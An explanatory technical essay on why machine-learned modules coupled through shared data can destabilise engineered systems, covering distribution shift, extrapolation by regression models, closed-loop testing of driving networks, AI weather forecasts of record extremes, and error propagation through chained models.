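# Why modules coupled through shared data can destabilise a complex engineered system

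## Modules, shared data and unfamiliar conditions

Large engineered systems, such as power grids, self-driving cars and computer models of the climate, consist of modules. A module is a part with its own inputs, outputs and task. Engineers often build and test modules separately, which lets several teams work at once, each on a piece small enough to understand. A known weakness of this approach is that the assembled system can misbehave even when every module passes its own test.

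Telephone engineers encountered this problem in the early 1990s, as networks gained features from many manufacturers. Call forwarding and call waiting each worked alone, but they had conflicting rules for a call arriving on a busy line. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, give this as the standard example and ask what happens to the problem when modules are machine-learned, meaning that engineers fit them to past data instead of writing their rules. They cite Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, which combines 18 such models.

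### Coupling through shared data

Two modules are coupled when a change in one changes what the other does. *Structured design* (Stevens, Myers and Constantine, 1974), an early guide to dividing up programs, distinguished two ways for modules to exchange data. One module can pass another the values it needs as explicit arguments in a call, or several modules can read and write a common store, such as a block of global variables.

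Their example of what goes wrong with the second method involves READT, a module that reads a line from a terminal. READT takes the terminal's address from a variable inside another module, GETCOMM, which fetches commands. A programmer then adds GETDATA, which reuses READT to fetch data from a different terminal. GETDATA overwrites the address before calling READT, so GETCOMM next fetches its command from the wrong terminal, even though its own code has not changed. If READT had received the address as an argument, GETCOMM and GETDATA could not have interfered with each other.

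A shared data store couples all the modules that use it, even when their tasks are unrelated. Stevens and colleagues counted the paths along which a change or an error can travel. M modules form M(M − 1) ordered pairs, and each of N shared items adds one path per pair, so there are N·M(M − 1) paths in total. Three modules with 25 shared variables have 150 paths, and adding a fourth module doubles that to 300. The formula counts all paths equally, though most will never carry anything harmful, so it is a better measure of how much an engineer would have to check than of the probability of failure.

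Modules that pass data as arguments are still coupled. Stevens and colleagues note that modules passing no data at all are not parts of one system. The receiving module can also handle a value badly even when its name, type and units are right, which matters a great deal for fitted modules. "Shared data" therefore means any data that two or more modules read or write, including one module's output used by another, a common sensor or file, and a common training record.

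### Chains, common sources and loops

In a chain of modules, one module's output is another's input. Kästner and colleagues use an image-captioning system as their main example. A detector lists the objects in a photograph with a confidence score for each, a language model turns the list into 500 candidate sentences, and a ranker picks one.

In a common-source arrangement, several modules read the same data. The captioning system also has this arrangement. Its detector and ranker both read the original photograph, so a blurred photograph can degrade both at once.

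In a feedback loop, a system's outputs affect its later inputs. When a neural network steers a car from camera images, for example, its steering changes where the car goes and therefore what the next image shows. Modules can form such a loop without sending each other data. In a smart home, the heater, ceiling fan and window controller all act on the same air, so each can change the temperature that the others respond to.

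A feedback loop can also run slowly, through retraining. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes an "outer" improvement loop for systems that keep encountering unforeseen situations. When a car encounters a new kind of vehicle, engineers collect examples, retrain the perception module and adjust the planning module. If other modules' actions influenced which examples were collected, their outputs feed back into the system through the training data, long after they were produced.

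### Three ways of leaving the record

Many fitted modules are regression models. Regression uses past pairs of inputs and numerical outputs to choose a function from some family, such as straight lines or large neural networks. It picks the function whose outputs are closest on average to the recorded ones. A typical example is a grid operator's load forecast, which predicts demand in megawatts from temperature, wind, hour and day of the week. The model's training distribution is the range and relative frequency of the conditions in the record. The National Academies observe that safety between recorded points depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between two known cases should have an output between theirs.

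Conditions can depart from the record when an input takes values the record lacks. The Southwest Power Pool runs the grid across part of the central United States. During Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, its peak-load forecasts were off by 9%. Its spokesperson told S&P Global that extreme wind chill "without adequate historical data" had made it hard to determine the effect on demand.

Familiar values can also occur in a new combination. PJM, the grid operator for a large area of the eastern United States, forecast demand of about 127,000 megawatts for 23 December and saw about 136,000. According to the American Public Power Association, PJM's review attributed the unprecedented December demand to rapidly falling temperatures coinciding with a holiday weekend. PJM had plenty of records of both cold days and holidays, but in its slides, PJM (2023) described that weekend's load as an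 "extreme outlier in magnitude and timing" compared with the previous ten years.

Neither case isolates the load models' own errors, because load forecasts depend on weather forecasts, some of which were also wrong. An official of the Texas grid operator said the cold was deeper and arrived faster than the national weather models had predicted. The Southwest Power Pool suspected that its load models had lowered expected demand because of forecast snow and ice that never came. Some of the error in that storm probably originated in the weather forecasts, with the load models responding as fitted to incorrect inputs.

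New combinations of inputs are easy to miss. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives a formal example in which two normally distributed inputs keep their means and variances while the correlation between them changes. A monitor that checks each input separately will not detect this change.

The remaining departure is a changed relation, where the same input now goes with a different output. Statisticians write p(x) for the distribution of inputs and p(y|x) for the distribution of outputs given an input. They call a change in p(x) covariate shift if p(y|x) stays the same. This covers both new values and new combinations; the example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) is a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. A change in p(y|x) is called concept shift,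 which *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) finds in traffic signal control. A controller reads the number of vehicles in each lane, and once traffic patterns have changed, the same count can be followed by very different traffic over the next few minutes.

These categories are less firm than the notation suggests, because they depend largely on which inputs the model has. During Elliott, a load model with an input for holidays would have met a new combination of inputs, while a model without one would have met what looked like a changed relation between temperature and demand. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) describes a deeper difficulty. The usual measure of concept shift averages the gap between the old relation and the new one over a set of inputs. Where new inputs fall outside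 the region that the record covers, the record does not determine the old relation, so the average can take any value, and no amount of data from the old conditions will settle it. The paper instead pairs new inputs mostly with nearby old ones and compares the outputs across each pair. The result can be estimated, but it measures something slightly different, which is how far outputs now differ from those in the most similar familiar cases.

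"Out-of-distribution" describes conditions that were absent from the training distribution or very rare in it. The training data contains some examples of rare conditions, but fitting gives them little weight. The National Academies describe statistical learning as giving up accuracy on rare cases to gain accuracy on common ones, so errors increase if the rare cases become common, as when a hospital with a different mix of patients adopts an imaging model from a university hospital. Average test scores barely reflect the errors on rare cases. If one hour in a thousand is extreme and the model's error in that hour is twenty times the usual, the average error rises by only about 2%. Adding examples or giving more weight to existing ones can help with rare conditions, but reweighting can't help with new conditions because the training data contains no examples of them.

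### Stability

A system is stable if small disturbances die away in it, and unstable if they grow. In a shower with a long pipe between tap and head, someone who turns the tap slightly and waits will settle on a comfortable temperature. Someone who turns it hard, and turns it again before the water from the last turn has arrived, will make the water swing further and further between too hot and too cold. This can happen even if both people judge the temperature accurately, because their loop gains differ. Loop gain is the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks in one trip round the loop.

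Instability is different from error. PJM's forecast was wrong, about 9,000 megawatts too low, but a perfectly stable system can produce a wrong output. A system can also settle on an implausible "solution", a set of values that satisfies every module's rules at once but describes something that could not be the case. A mild example is the captioning system's "A blender sitting on top of a cake", for a photograph with no blender in it. Nothing grows in such a case, so an alarm for runaway values would not go off. A growing disturbance may begin with an error too small to matter, which becomes a problem only because each trip round the loop amplifies it.

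### Isolated and coupled tests

An isolated test runs one module on recorded inputs and compares its outputs with recorded answers. A coupled test runs the module inside the whole system, so its outputs affect its later inputs. Driving researchers often call these open-loop and closed-loop tests, and climate modellers call them offline and online.

In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) tested three publicly available steering networks, both in isolation and coupled to a simulated car, in 90 scenarios with varied roads, weather and traffic. A network passed the isolated test if its steering angle was wrong by less than 2.5° on average, and the coupled test if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre. The two results differed in 45.5%, 63.3% and 60.0% of the scenarios for the three networks. Summed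 across the three networks, the paper's counts give 194 passes in the isolated test, and in 150 of those the car strayed too far in the coupled test. The reverse happened twice, both times by a small margin and on a short road.

In one scenario the error stayed below 1° on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres off centre. Ul Haq and colleagues attribute this to small errors adding up as the car moves. That need not be instability in the strict sense, since a slight, steady pull to one side can take a car out of its lane without the system amplifying any disturbance.

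These proportions should not be applied to current cars, because the networks were weak and failed the coupled test in 224 of 270 runs. But the gap persists in newer systems. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares system rankings using published scores. Across seven systems, the distance between the predicted path and the recorded reference path had no significant correlation with performance in simulated driving (ρ = −0.36, where −1 would mean that a smaller distance always went with better driving). The system with the smallest distance error had the second-worst driving score. A composite isolated score that counts collisions, departures from the road and progress correlated much more strongly with driving performance across eight systems (ρ = 0.90), although the system it ranked third came fifth in simulated driving because it drove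 too cautiously. Eight systems is a small sample, and the scores come from other people's tables, but this is decent evidence that much of the gap comes from the choice of what to measure.

Some of the difference between isolated and coupled test results will remain whichever metric is used. As *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains, an isolated test scores a module on situations created by an expert driver, while a coupled test scores it on situations created by its own outputs. Once a car has drifted to the edge of its lane, its camera captures images that rarely appear in recordings of careful human driving. The feedback loop has then produced unfamiliar conditions on an ordinary road in ordinary weather. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) compares isolated tests to unit tests in conventional software and considers them ineffective for judging a self-driving car, because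 nobody can trace forward from small individual errors to the eventual failure.

### Why fitted modules are hard to reason about separately

Unit tests work better for conventional software because they check a module against a specification, which states which outputs are correct for any valid input. Kästner and colleagues give the example of tax software with three modules, which compute income, compute deductions and write the return. If each module is correct for the inputs it receives, the return is correct. If the return is wrong, an engineer can find the faulty module by checking each one's output against its inputs; a deductions module that worked properly from a wrong income figure is not at fault. Repairing a module never makes the whole less correct, though it may expose other bugs that the original fault was hiding.

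None of this holds for the captioning system. Nobody can write down what makes a caption correct, which is why its builders used machine learning. In the example of the blender on the cake, the detector reported, with low confidence, a blender that was not there. The language model produced an odd sentence from the words it received and ranked it only 108th of 500, but the ranker chose it anyway. Any of the three modules could have prevented the result, and there is no agreed standard for deciding which one failed.

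Correcting one module's output can also introduce new errors. The system captioned another photograph "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", although the picture contained no computer. When researchers replaced the detector's output with a perfect list of objects, the new caption described a person in glasses holding the bear, but there was no person in the picture either. Kästner and colleagues tentatively suggest that the corrected list gave more weight to the glasses, and that the language model rated a person in glasses as more plausible than a bear in glasses.

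Accuracy figures for individual modules cannot be combined to predict the accuracy of the whole system. If a module is right 95% of the time on its test set, the 5% of cases it gets wrong may all occur in the particular situation where the next module uses its outputs.

Kästner and colleagues qualify the contrast. Most conventional specifications are informal and incomplete, and modules that meet theirs can still conflict. In one of their examples, one blog plugin replaces the text "[:weather:]" with a forecast and another turns ":]" into a smiley. If the smiley plugin runs first, it mangles the weather tag. They also grant that dividing a system into modules usually works even when the assumptions behind the division are imperfect.

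The argument applies only partly to regression models. Unlike a caption, a load forecast has a single right answer, which engineers can measure on the grid the next day. They can then tell which forecast was wrong and by how much, but they have no guarantee beforehand that covers every valid input. The National Academies attribute this to the training data, which are in effect the specification of a learned component. That specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs.

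## How regression models behave outside their training data

A regression model returns a number for any input, even one far from all its training data. For such inputs, the prediction depends heavily on which family of functions the engineers chose. A straight line is the easiest case to analyse because there is an exact formula for the uncertainty of its predictions.

### What the formula for a straight line leaves out

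Suppose n recorded points lie on a true straight line, apart from random noise with variance σ². An engineer fits a line by least squares, which means choosing the line with the smallest total squared error on the record, and uses it to predict a new observation at the input x₀. The error of that prediction has variance

σ²(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx),

where x̄ is the average recorded input and Sxx is the sum of the squared distances of the recorded inputs from x̄.

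The 1 stands for the noise in the new observation itself, which no amount of data removes. The 1/n is the uncertainty in the line's height at x̄, where the fitted height is an average of n noisy outputs. The last term comes from error in the slope. This error tilts the line about the centre of the data, so the resulting prediction error grows in proportion to the distance from x̄, and its variance grows with the square of that distance. Sxx is in the denominator because widely spread inputs determine a slope better than the same number of inputs bunched together.

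The formula gives surprisingly little warning that an input lies outside the range of the training data. With 100 inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1, Sxx is about 8.3. The standard deviation of the error is about 1.005σ at the centre and 1.33σ at x₀ = 3, which is two range-widths beyond the edge of the data. With 10,000 inputs, the figure at x₀ = 3 falls to about 1.004σ.

Those figures are correct if the relation is a straight line up to x = 3. The formula accounts for noise but not for a wrong model form. Suppose the true relation is y = x², without noise, and the engineer fits a line to it on the range from 0 to 1. The best line is y = x − 1/6. Its error at any x is x² − x + 1/6, which is at most 0.17 inside the range, at the two ends. At x = 3 the line gives 2.83 but the true value is 9, so the error is 6.17, or 37 times the largest error inside the range.

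An engineer who mistook the misfit within the training range for noise would estimate σ at about 0.075. With 100 points, the formula would then give a standard deviation of about 0.1 at x = 3, but the actual error there is roughly sixty times that. A careful engineer would notice that the curve lies above the line at both ends and below it in the middle. But if the data also contained real noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, a standard test for curvature on 100 points would usually miss this pattern.

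### Bounded and unbounded outputs

Other kinds of model can follow the curve y = x² closely between 0 and 1 but predict different values at 3. The table gives idealised values for models fitted on that range.

| Model | Behaviour far outside the record | Output at x = 3 (truth: 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Continues along the line | 2.83 |
| Quadratic polynomial | Grows as x² | 9 |
| ReLU network | Becomes nearly a straight line | About 5 |
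| Random forest | Stays constant | About 1 |
| Gaussian process, short range, assumed mean of 0 | Returns to the assumed mean | About 0 |

The quadratic is right only because the true function is also quadratic. Higher-degree polynomials are risky because an error in the coefficient of a high power can have little effect on the output inside the training range but a very large effect outside it. An error of 0.01 in the coefficient of x⁶ changes the output by at most 0.01 between x = 0 and x = 1, but by 7.29 at x = 3.

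A ReLU network is a neural network whose units pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones, so its output consists of straight pieces joined together. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that, beyond the training data, the output became nearly linear almost immediately along any direction away from the origin. Straight lines fitted to the outputs there accounted for more than 99% of the variation in every case. Their proof covers only idealised two-layer networks of infinite width, but networks of various depths and widths behaved the same way in experiments. These networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. The "about 5" in the table assumes a network that fits the curve perfectly inside the training range and then continues at the slope it has reached at x = 1, which leaves an error of 4.

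A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which divides the inputs into boxes and outputs the average recorded value in the box. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) points out that a forest's predictions therefore can't go outside the range of the recorded outputs. This caused problems in forecasting corn yields, because some years were hotter and drier than any in the training data. *Progression* (2024) compared four methods on simulated data that shifted well beyond the training data in several ways, and the ordinary forest did worst in every case. A forest that fits a line in each neighbourhood did much better, but its output can grow without limit. *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024) uses trees to set the parameters of a time-series model, so the parameters stay within familiar limits while the forecasts can go beyond them.

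A Gaussian process starts from an assumed average output and an assumption about how similar the outputs at nearby inputs are. Under the most common assumptions, recorded points have less influence on predictions farther from them, so the prediction gradually returns to the assumed average as inputs move away from the data. The calculated uncertainty also grows, which is a better warning than the straight line's formula provides. But it grows only up to a limit, and engineers usually set that limit from the same recorded data, so the limit can be far too low.

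A bounded output is safer in one respect, because the next module never receives an absurd value, but the error can still grow without limit. The forest is wrong by 8 at x = 3, which is worse than the straight line, and no range check would catch the error because the output is a familiar size. An unbounded output is easier to notice but can do more damage. For example, neural networks have crashed climate models they were running in.

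A bound on a model's output helps only if the real quantity is bounded too. Reimers, ElGhawi and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of Machine Learning Models in Extrapolating to a Changing Climate*, used a simulation of photosynthesis in which some factors stop responding in extreme weather. Four researchers each built a different type of model without knowing which input was which. On their accuracy scale, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than always predicting the average. All four models scored above 0.9 on recorded examples set aside for testing and above 0.7 at sites on other continents. In a changed climate, three scored below 0.6, and the fourth, a network with a built-in maximum output, did best. Because there was only one model of each type, its advantage may partly reflect who built it, but the other three all scored much lower in the changed climate than on the examples set aside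 for testing.

### Inputs that stop moving together

A new combination of familiar values, like PJM's cold holiday weekend, also forces a model to extrapolate. Suppose a model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the true relationship is y = x₁, and x₁ = x₂ throughout the record. Any pair of weights that adds up to 1 then fits the record perfectly, including (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2). The values 0 and 1 may each have occurred thousands of times in the record, but when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first pair predicts 0.5 and the second predicts 3, while the true value is 1.

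The prediction at that point is w₁, so there is no limit to its error. Many fitting methods penalise large weights, which here would select (0.5, 0.5). This keeps the error modest but does not recover the true weights, because the record contains no information about which input matters. The variance formula for several inputs does show the problem, because the record has no spread in x₁ − x₂ and the formula therefore gives an infinite variance for any prediction that depends on that difference. Penalised models and neural networks still give a definite prediction in such cases.

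Another module may have kept x₁ and x₂ in step. For example, a controller might hold two rooms at the same temperature while a second module, fitted to the building's records, predicts heating demand from both thermometers. The records can't show how much of the demand comes from each room. The forecasts may be accurate for years, until someone updates the controller to let one room cool at night. They can then be badly wrong, even though the weather and the building haven't changed and the new controller may work as intended. The two modules were coupled through the training records, and an engineer who inspected only their present connections could easily overlook this.

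Xu and colleagues found the same dependence on missing combinations in neural networks. Their ReLU networks extrapolated linear functions well, provided the training data extended in every direction from the origin. The errors were much larger when one input never varied or some inputs took only one sign. They give the example of a collection of images in which camels appear only in deserts.

### Equal test scores, different models

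The choice between (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) is a small example of underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) use this term in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* for a training procedure that could return many models with about the same score on held-out data. These models can behave very differently in use. With large neural networks, the model an engineer gets may depend on the random seed, an arbitrary number that determines the network's starting weights, among other things.

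Their experiments varied only choices of this kind and then tested the resulting models on inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour, known as stress tests. The models' results differed in every field examined, including computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

Underspecification is different from a fault that the training data forces on a model. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought cancerous. Ink predicted cancer in the training data, so any model with the best possible score had to use it, and retraining would have produced the same defect. Underspecified models differ in their defects, so engineers can look for underspecification by training several copies with different seeds and comparing them on unusual inputs. Disagreement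 suggests underspecification, but agreement proves little, since a hundred random forests fitted to the curve would all predict about 1 at x = 3.

Retraining one module changes a modular system, even if the training data stay the same. The new version can match the old one when tested in isolation and still send different values to the next module in conditions the training data did not cover.

More data of the same kind may not help. Many systems that change over time have several possible long-run behaviours. A simulated neuron, for instance, can fire repeatedly or settle at rest, depending on its starting state. If all the recorded runs start from states that lead to one behaviour, many models will fit those runs but give different predictions for the other. In *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) prove that general-purpose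 models without suitable built-in structure will generally not recover the unseen behaviour, however well they reproduce the recorded one.

Built-in structure can make up for some of the missing data. In work by Xu and colleagues, networks that compute shortest paths worked on larger graphs than any in training because their design already included the task's nonlinear step, leaving only linear steps to learn. This approach requires the designer to know the right structure.

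### Record-breaking weather

Forecasters know much of the physics that governs the weather, and forecasts from models built with and without it are available for the same days. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a model based on the physics of the atmosphere, and HRES is that model's single high-resolution forecast. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi are neural networks fitted to ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

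Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested whether such networks fail in unprecedented conditions. Results from individual events had been mixed. In a talk on the paper, Zhang and colleagues noted that AI models forecast the 2021 North American winter storm well but did worse than the physics-based model HRES on that year's Pacific Northwest heatwave. They therefore collected every case in 2018 and 2020 in which temperature or wind at a point on land broke its 1979–2017 record for that calendar month. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020 alone.

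Across all days, GraphCast and Fuxi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks). In record-breaking cases, however, HRES had smaller errors than every AI model at almost all lead times. The AI forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records, and these errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues compare this to an implicit cap near the most extreme value in the training data. The AI models also tended to miss the same events, possibly because they had learned from the same data.

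Selecting cases by the observed outcome can favour a model that forecasts extremes too often. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by taking cases in which HRES and a version of GraphCast had both forecast a record, and HRES still had the smaller errors.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues replied in October 2026 with *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. They compared ensembles, which are sets of forecasts for the same time whose spread represents the uncertainty, for temperatures over land throughout 2022. Two were AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, and one was ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, IFS. They also included a statistically corrected IFS, since weather services usually correct raw output before issuing it. They defined a heat record as a temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour.

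They used the Brier score to assess the probability each ensemble gave to a record being broken. The score is the average squared gap between that probability and the outcome (1 if the record was broken, 0 if it wasn't). The skill score in the table is the percentage improvement on the raw IFS at a lead time of 72 hours. A record counts as missed if it lay above every member of the ensemble, and the share of records missed varied with the lead time.

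| Ensemble | Brier skill score, record heat | Records missed | Records observed ÷ records forecast, 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFS | 0 (baseline) | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| IFS, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% | About 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | About 0.97 |

The share of records missed is a weak measure by itself, because a wide enough ensemble misses no records. The corrected IFS misses as few as the AI models do, but it forecasts records too often. The raw IFS has too little spread and forecasts them too rarely. WeatherNext 2 has the best Brier score and forecasts about the right number of records, which is much harder to achieve by widening the ensemble.

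Zhang and colleagues had expected AI ensembles to have similar trouble with record-breaking events, since they learn from the same history. Wessel and colleagues argue that much of the earlier result came from comparing forecasts of different quantities. Training on squared error makes a model output the mean of the possible outcomes. If there is a 20% chance of 40 °C and an 80% chance of 34 °C, a model with exactly the right odds would still forecast 35.2 °C, which minimises the expected squared error. HRES simulates a single outcome, so it can forecast 40 °C.

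Averaging explains why the AI models forecast too few records better than it explains their larger errors on the days when records fell. If 40 °C occurs in the example, the mean has a squared error of about 23. A forecast drawn at random from the two outcomes has an expected squared error of 28.8, because four times in five it is 34 °C. Averaging alone should therefore have given the AI models smaller errors, even on record days. HRES evidently did better than a random draw. Wessel and colleagues found it above the IFS ensemble's mean in more than 80% of record cases, whereas a random draw would be above it about half the time. HRES may have carried extra information about those days, or it may simply have been warmer than the ensemble in general. Poor extrapolation by the single-forecast AI models also remains possible, and Wessel and colleagues accept that their results don't exclude it.

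Averaging has also been suggested as the reason very small disturbances grow far more slowly in AI weather models than in physics-based ones. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained networks on a simplified simulated atmosphere, always with the same squared-error target. Rapid growth appeared once the training data included the small, fast motions, so the target can't be the main cause of the slow growth. The networks trained on the full detail also had forecast errors about seven times larger. A fitted module can evidently be accurate partly because its sensitivity differs from that of the real system.

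Results for record-breaking weather depend heavily on the choice of reference data. Wessel and colleagues mostly took ECMWF's own starting conditions as the truth. These contain 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 are in both. Measured against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble did better than both AI ensembles on record heat at 72 hours and worse at 84 hours. Measurements from 5,778 weather stations are the best way to settle the disagreement, and against these the AI models' advantage was smaller than the headline figure. WeatherNext 2 had a skill score of 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours. Both AI ensembles missed about half of the station records, and IFS missed 62–63%.

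One year of heat data can't show that AI models extrapolate well in general. The number of independent tests is far below 795,818, because one heatwave breaks records at thousands of neighbouring points. The result may not hold for heavy rain, which varies less smoothly than temperature in space and time. ECMWF has also increased the resolution of its ensemble since then. A local record may resemble weather from elsewhere in a global model's training data, which is one suggested reason why GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well. A direct test would be to retrain the model without the extremes and see what it forecasts. The 2022 comparison does show that any weakness in extrapolation was too small to put the AI ensembles behind IFS on that year's heat, at least when judged against the stations and ECMWF's own data.

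Results for tropical cyclones are more mixed. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) evaluated forecasts of 178 storms. For 2025, they compared IFS with two AI ensembles, one of them FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2. FGN forecast the storm's location better for about 90% of the 41 storms that they could score. However, its peak winds were too weak at short and medium lead times, while those of IFS stayed within 10% of the reference. The spread of the AI ensembles was also still imperfect.

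The weak winds may be another case of predictions being capped at the edge of the training data, or the models may be reproducing an error in that data. Cyclone winds are too weak in ERA5, and the AI storms were similar in strength to ERA5's, even though the developers had trained both models further on ECMWF's more recent data. The comparison can't separate the two explanations.

A simulated climate avoids this problem because its true statistics are available. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on 100 years from a physics-based climate model and compared it with 50,000 runs of that model. When the network generated summers by itself, it got the frequency of heatwaves wrong, even for those that occur once in a few decades. But its forecasts were good enough to identify which physics-based runs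 were heading for extreme heat. The researchers therefore had the physics-based model produce all the weather and used the network only to rank the runs. By duplicating the runs heading for extreme heat and dropping others, they estimated the frequency of heatwaves as rare as one in 50,000 years from only 400 runs at a time.

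## How errors pass from one module to the next

In a one-way chain, no output returns to an earlier module, so errors can't grow uncontrollably through feedback. But the final error can still be much larger than the initial one.

### The two parts of a downstream error

Suppose a weather model sends a temperature forecast to a load model. Write t for the true temperature, t̂ for the forecast, g for the load model and g* for the true relation between temperature and load. The error in the load forecast is

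g(t̂) − g*(t) = [g(t̂) − g(t)] + [g(t) − g*(t)].

The first bracket is the error from the weather forecast. For a small forecast error, it is roughly g′(t) × (t̂ − t), the upstream error multiplied by the load model's sensitivity. The second bracket is the load model's own error, which it would make even with a perfect temperature forecast. This error is often large when t lies outside the load model's training data.

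Suppose the load model adds 500 megawatts for each degree the temperature falls, and the weather forecast is 4 degrees too warm. The weather error then makes the load forecast 2,000 megawatts too low. If the load model's own error makes the forecast another 1,500 megawatts too low, the total error is 3,500. If the model's error is 1,500 too high instead, the total is only 500, and both faults may go unnoticed. Engineers can separate the two errors afterwards by rerunning the load model with the actual weather. This would be one way to find out how much of the error during Winter Storm Elliott came from the weather forecasts.

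In a longer chain, every module multiplies the error it receives. A unit error that passes through three modules, each with a sensitivity of 0.8, comes out as 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. If unfamiliar inputs raise each sensitivity to 2, the same error comes out as 8. Making each module 2.5 times as sensitive therefore makes the whole chain almost 16 times as sensitive.

Errors that the modules themselves introduce also pass down the chain. If each of the three modules adds an error of 0.1 in the same direction, together they contribute 0.24 to the final error when the sensitivity is 0.8 and 0.7 when it is 2. The accumulated total stays below 0.5 at a sensitivity of 0.8, however many modules the chain has, but more than doubles with each added module at a sensitivity of 2.

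A module's sensitivity to input errors can rise sharply outside its training data. A polynomial with an error of 0.01 in its coefficient of x⁶ has a slope that is wrong by at most 0.06 between x = 0 and x = 1, but by 14.6 at x = 3. Low sensitivity isn't always better. A random forest gives a constant output beyond its training data, so it passes on no upstream error there, but it also doesn't respond to real changes in the input. If the true relation is y = x², even a perfect module would multiply a small upstream error by 6 at x = 3, because that is the true slope.

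Upstream errors can also expose sensitivities that were not apparent in the training data. The earlier model with weights 3 and −2 behaves like a module with a sensitivity of 1 while its two inputs stay equal, but if an upstream fault raises only the first input by 1, the output rises by 3. Faults often affect only one input, so they can create combinations that never occurred in the record, even when the outside world is behaving normally. A large fault may also push an input far outside its usual range. The product of error and sensitivity is then a poor approximation of the output error, because the slope at the true value gives little information about the model's output so far away.

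### Modules fitted to each other's mistakes

Engineers often fit a downstream module to the values an upstream module actually produces, including its consistent errors. If a weather model always forecasts temperatures 2 degrees too low, a load model fitted to those forecasts will compensate by adding 2 degrees. When someone later corrects the weather model, the load model still adds the 2 degrees, so it predicts the load for a day 2 degrees warmer than the real one.

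Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), engineers at Google, warned of this in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. They call the general problem entanglement and sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the distribution of one input changes and engineers retrain the model, the weights on all the other inputs may change too. Adding or removing an input, changing a learning setting or selecting different data can have the same effect. The slogan is too strong if taken literally, since plenty of changes do no noticeable harm, but engineers can't tell in advance which changes are harmless.

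A correction cascade forms when engineers fit one model to correct another's outputs, and then correct that model with another. Suppose a company has a good load forecast for a region and needs one for a single city. The quick solution is to train a small model to correct the regional forecast. Someone else then needs a forecast for holidays in that city and adds a second correction. Each correction depends on the errors of the models before it, so a better regional forecast can make the city forecasts worse. Sculley and colleagues call this an "improvement deadlock", in which improving any one model harms the whole system. They recommend either giving the original model inputs that distinguish the different cases or accepting the extra work of a separate model.

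Sometimes the owners of a model don't know the chain exists. A model may write its predictions to a log, and another team may start using the log as an input without telling anyone. Sculley and colleagues call such a team's system an undeclared consumer. The owners can't check how a change affects a module they don't know about, and the undeclared consumer may create a feedback loop that nobody designed. Restricting access to the predictions helps, as do tools that list which models use which data, but these tools were much rarer than the equivalent ones for program code. A downstream team can protect itself by using a frozen copy of the upstream model until it has checked the new version, though the copy gradually goes out of date.

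These warnings come from experience with working systems. Sculley and colleagues didn't measure how often each problem occurs or how much it costs.

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, which helps most when their errors are uncorrelated. Improving one model can therefore make the ensemble worse if its remaining errors are more correlated with the others'. Suppose two models have uncorrelated errors, each with a variance of 1, so that their average has an error variance of 0.5. An engineer then replaces one with a model whose error variance is 0.8 but whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the other's. The error variance of the average rises to 0.67. Even the best choice of weights lowers it only to 0.66.

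### Improvements that retraining can't rescue

Retraining would fix the load model that allows for an error of 2 degrees, but not the ensemble. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied such cases in *Fixes That Fail*. They define a self-defeating improvement as a change that improves an upstream model on its own test but makes at least one downstream model worse, even after engineers have retrained every downstream model on the new outputs.

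For a chain of two models, they compare the downstream model's average loss, which is its score for being wrong, with the lowest loss that any model could achieve from the original data. They split the gap into three parts:

downstream gap = upstream error + downstream approximation error + downstream estimation error.

The upstream error is the loss that would remain if the downstream model made the best possible use of the upstream outputs. The approximation error is the extra loss from restricting the downstream model to a limited family, such as straight lines, which may not include that best use. The estimation error is the further loss from limited training data and an imperfect fitting method. This split concerns average performance after retraining, whereas the two brackets above describe a single prediction by a fixed model.

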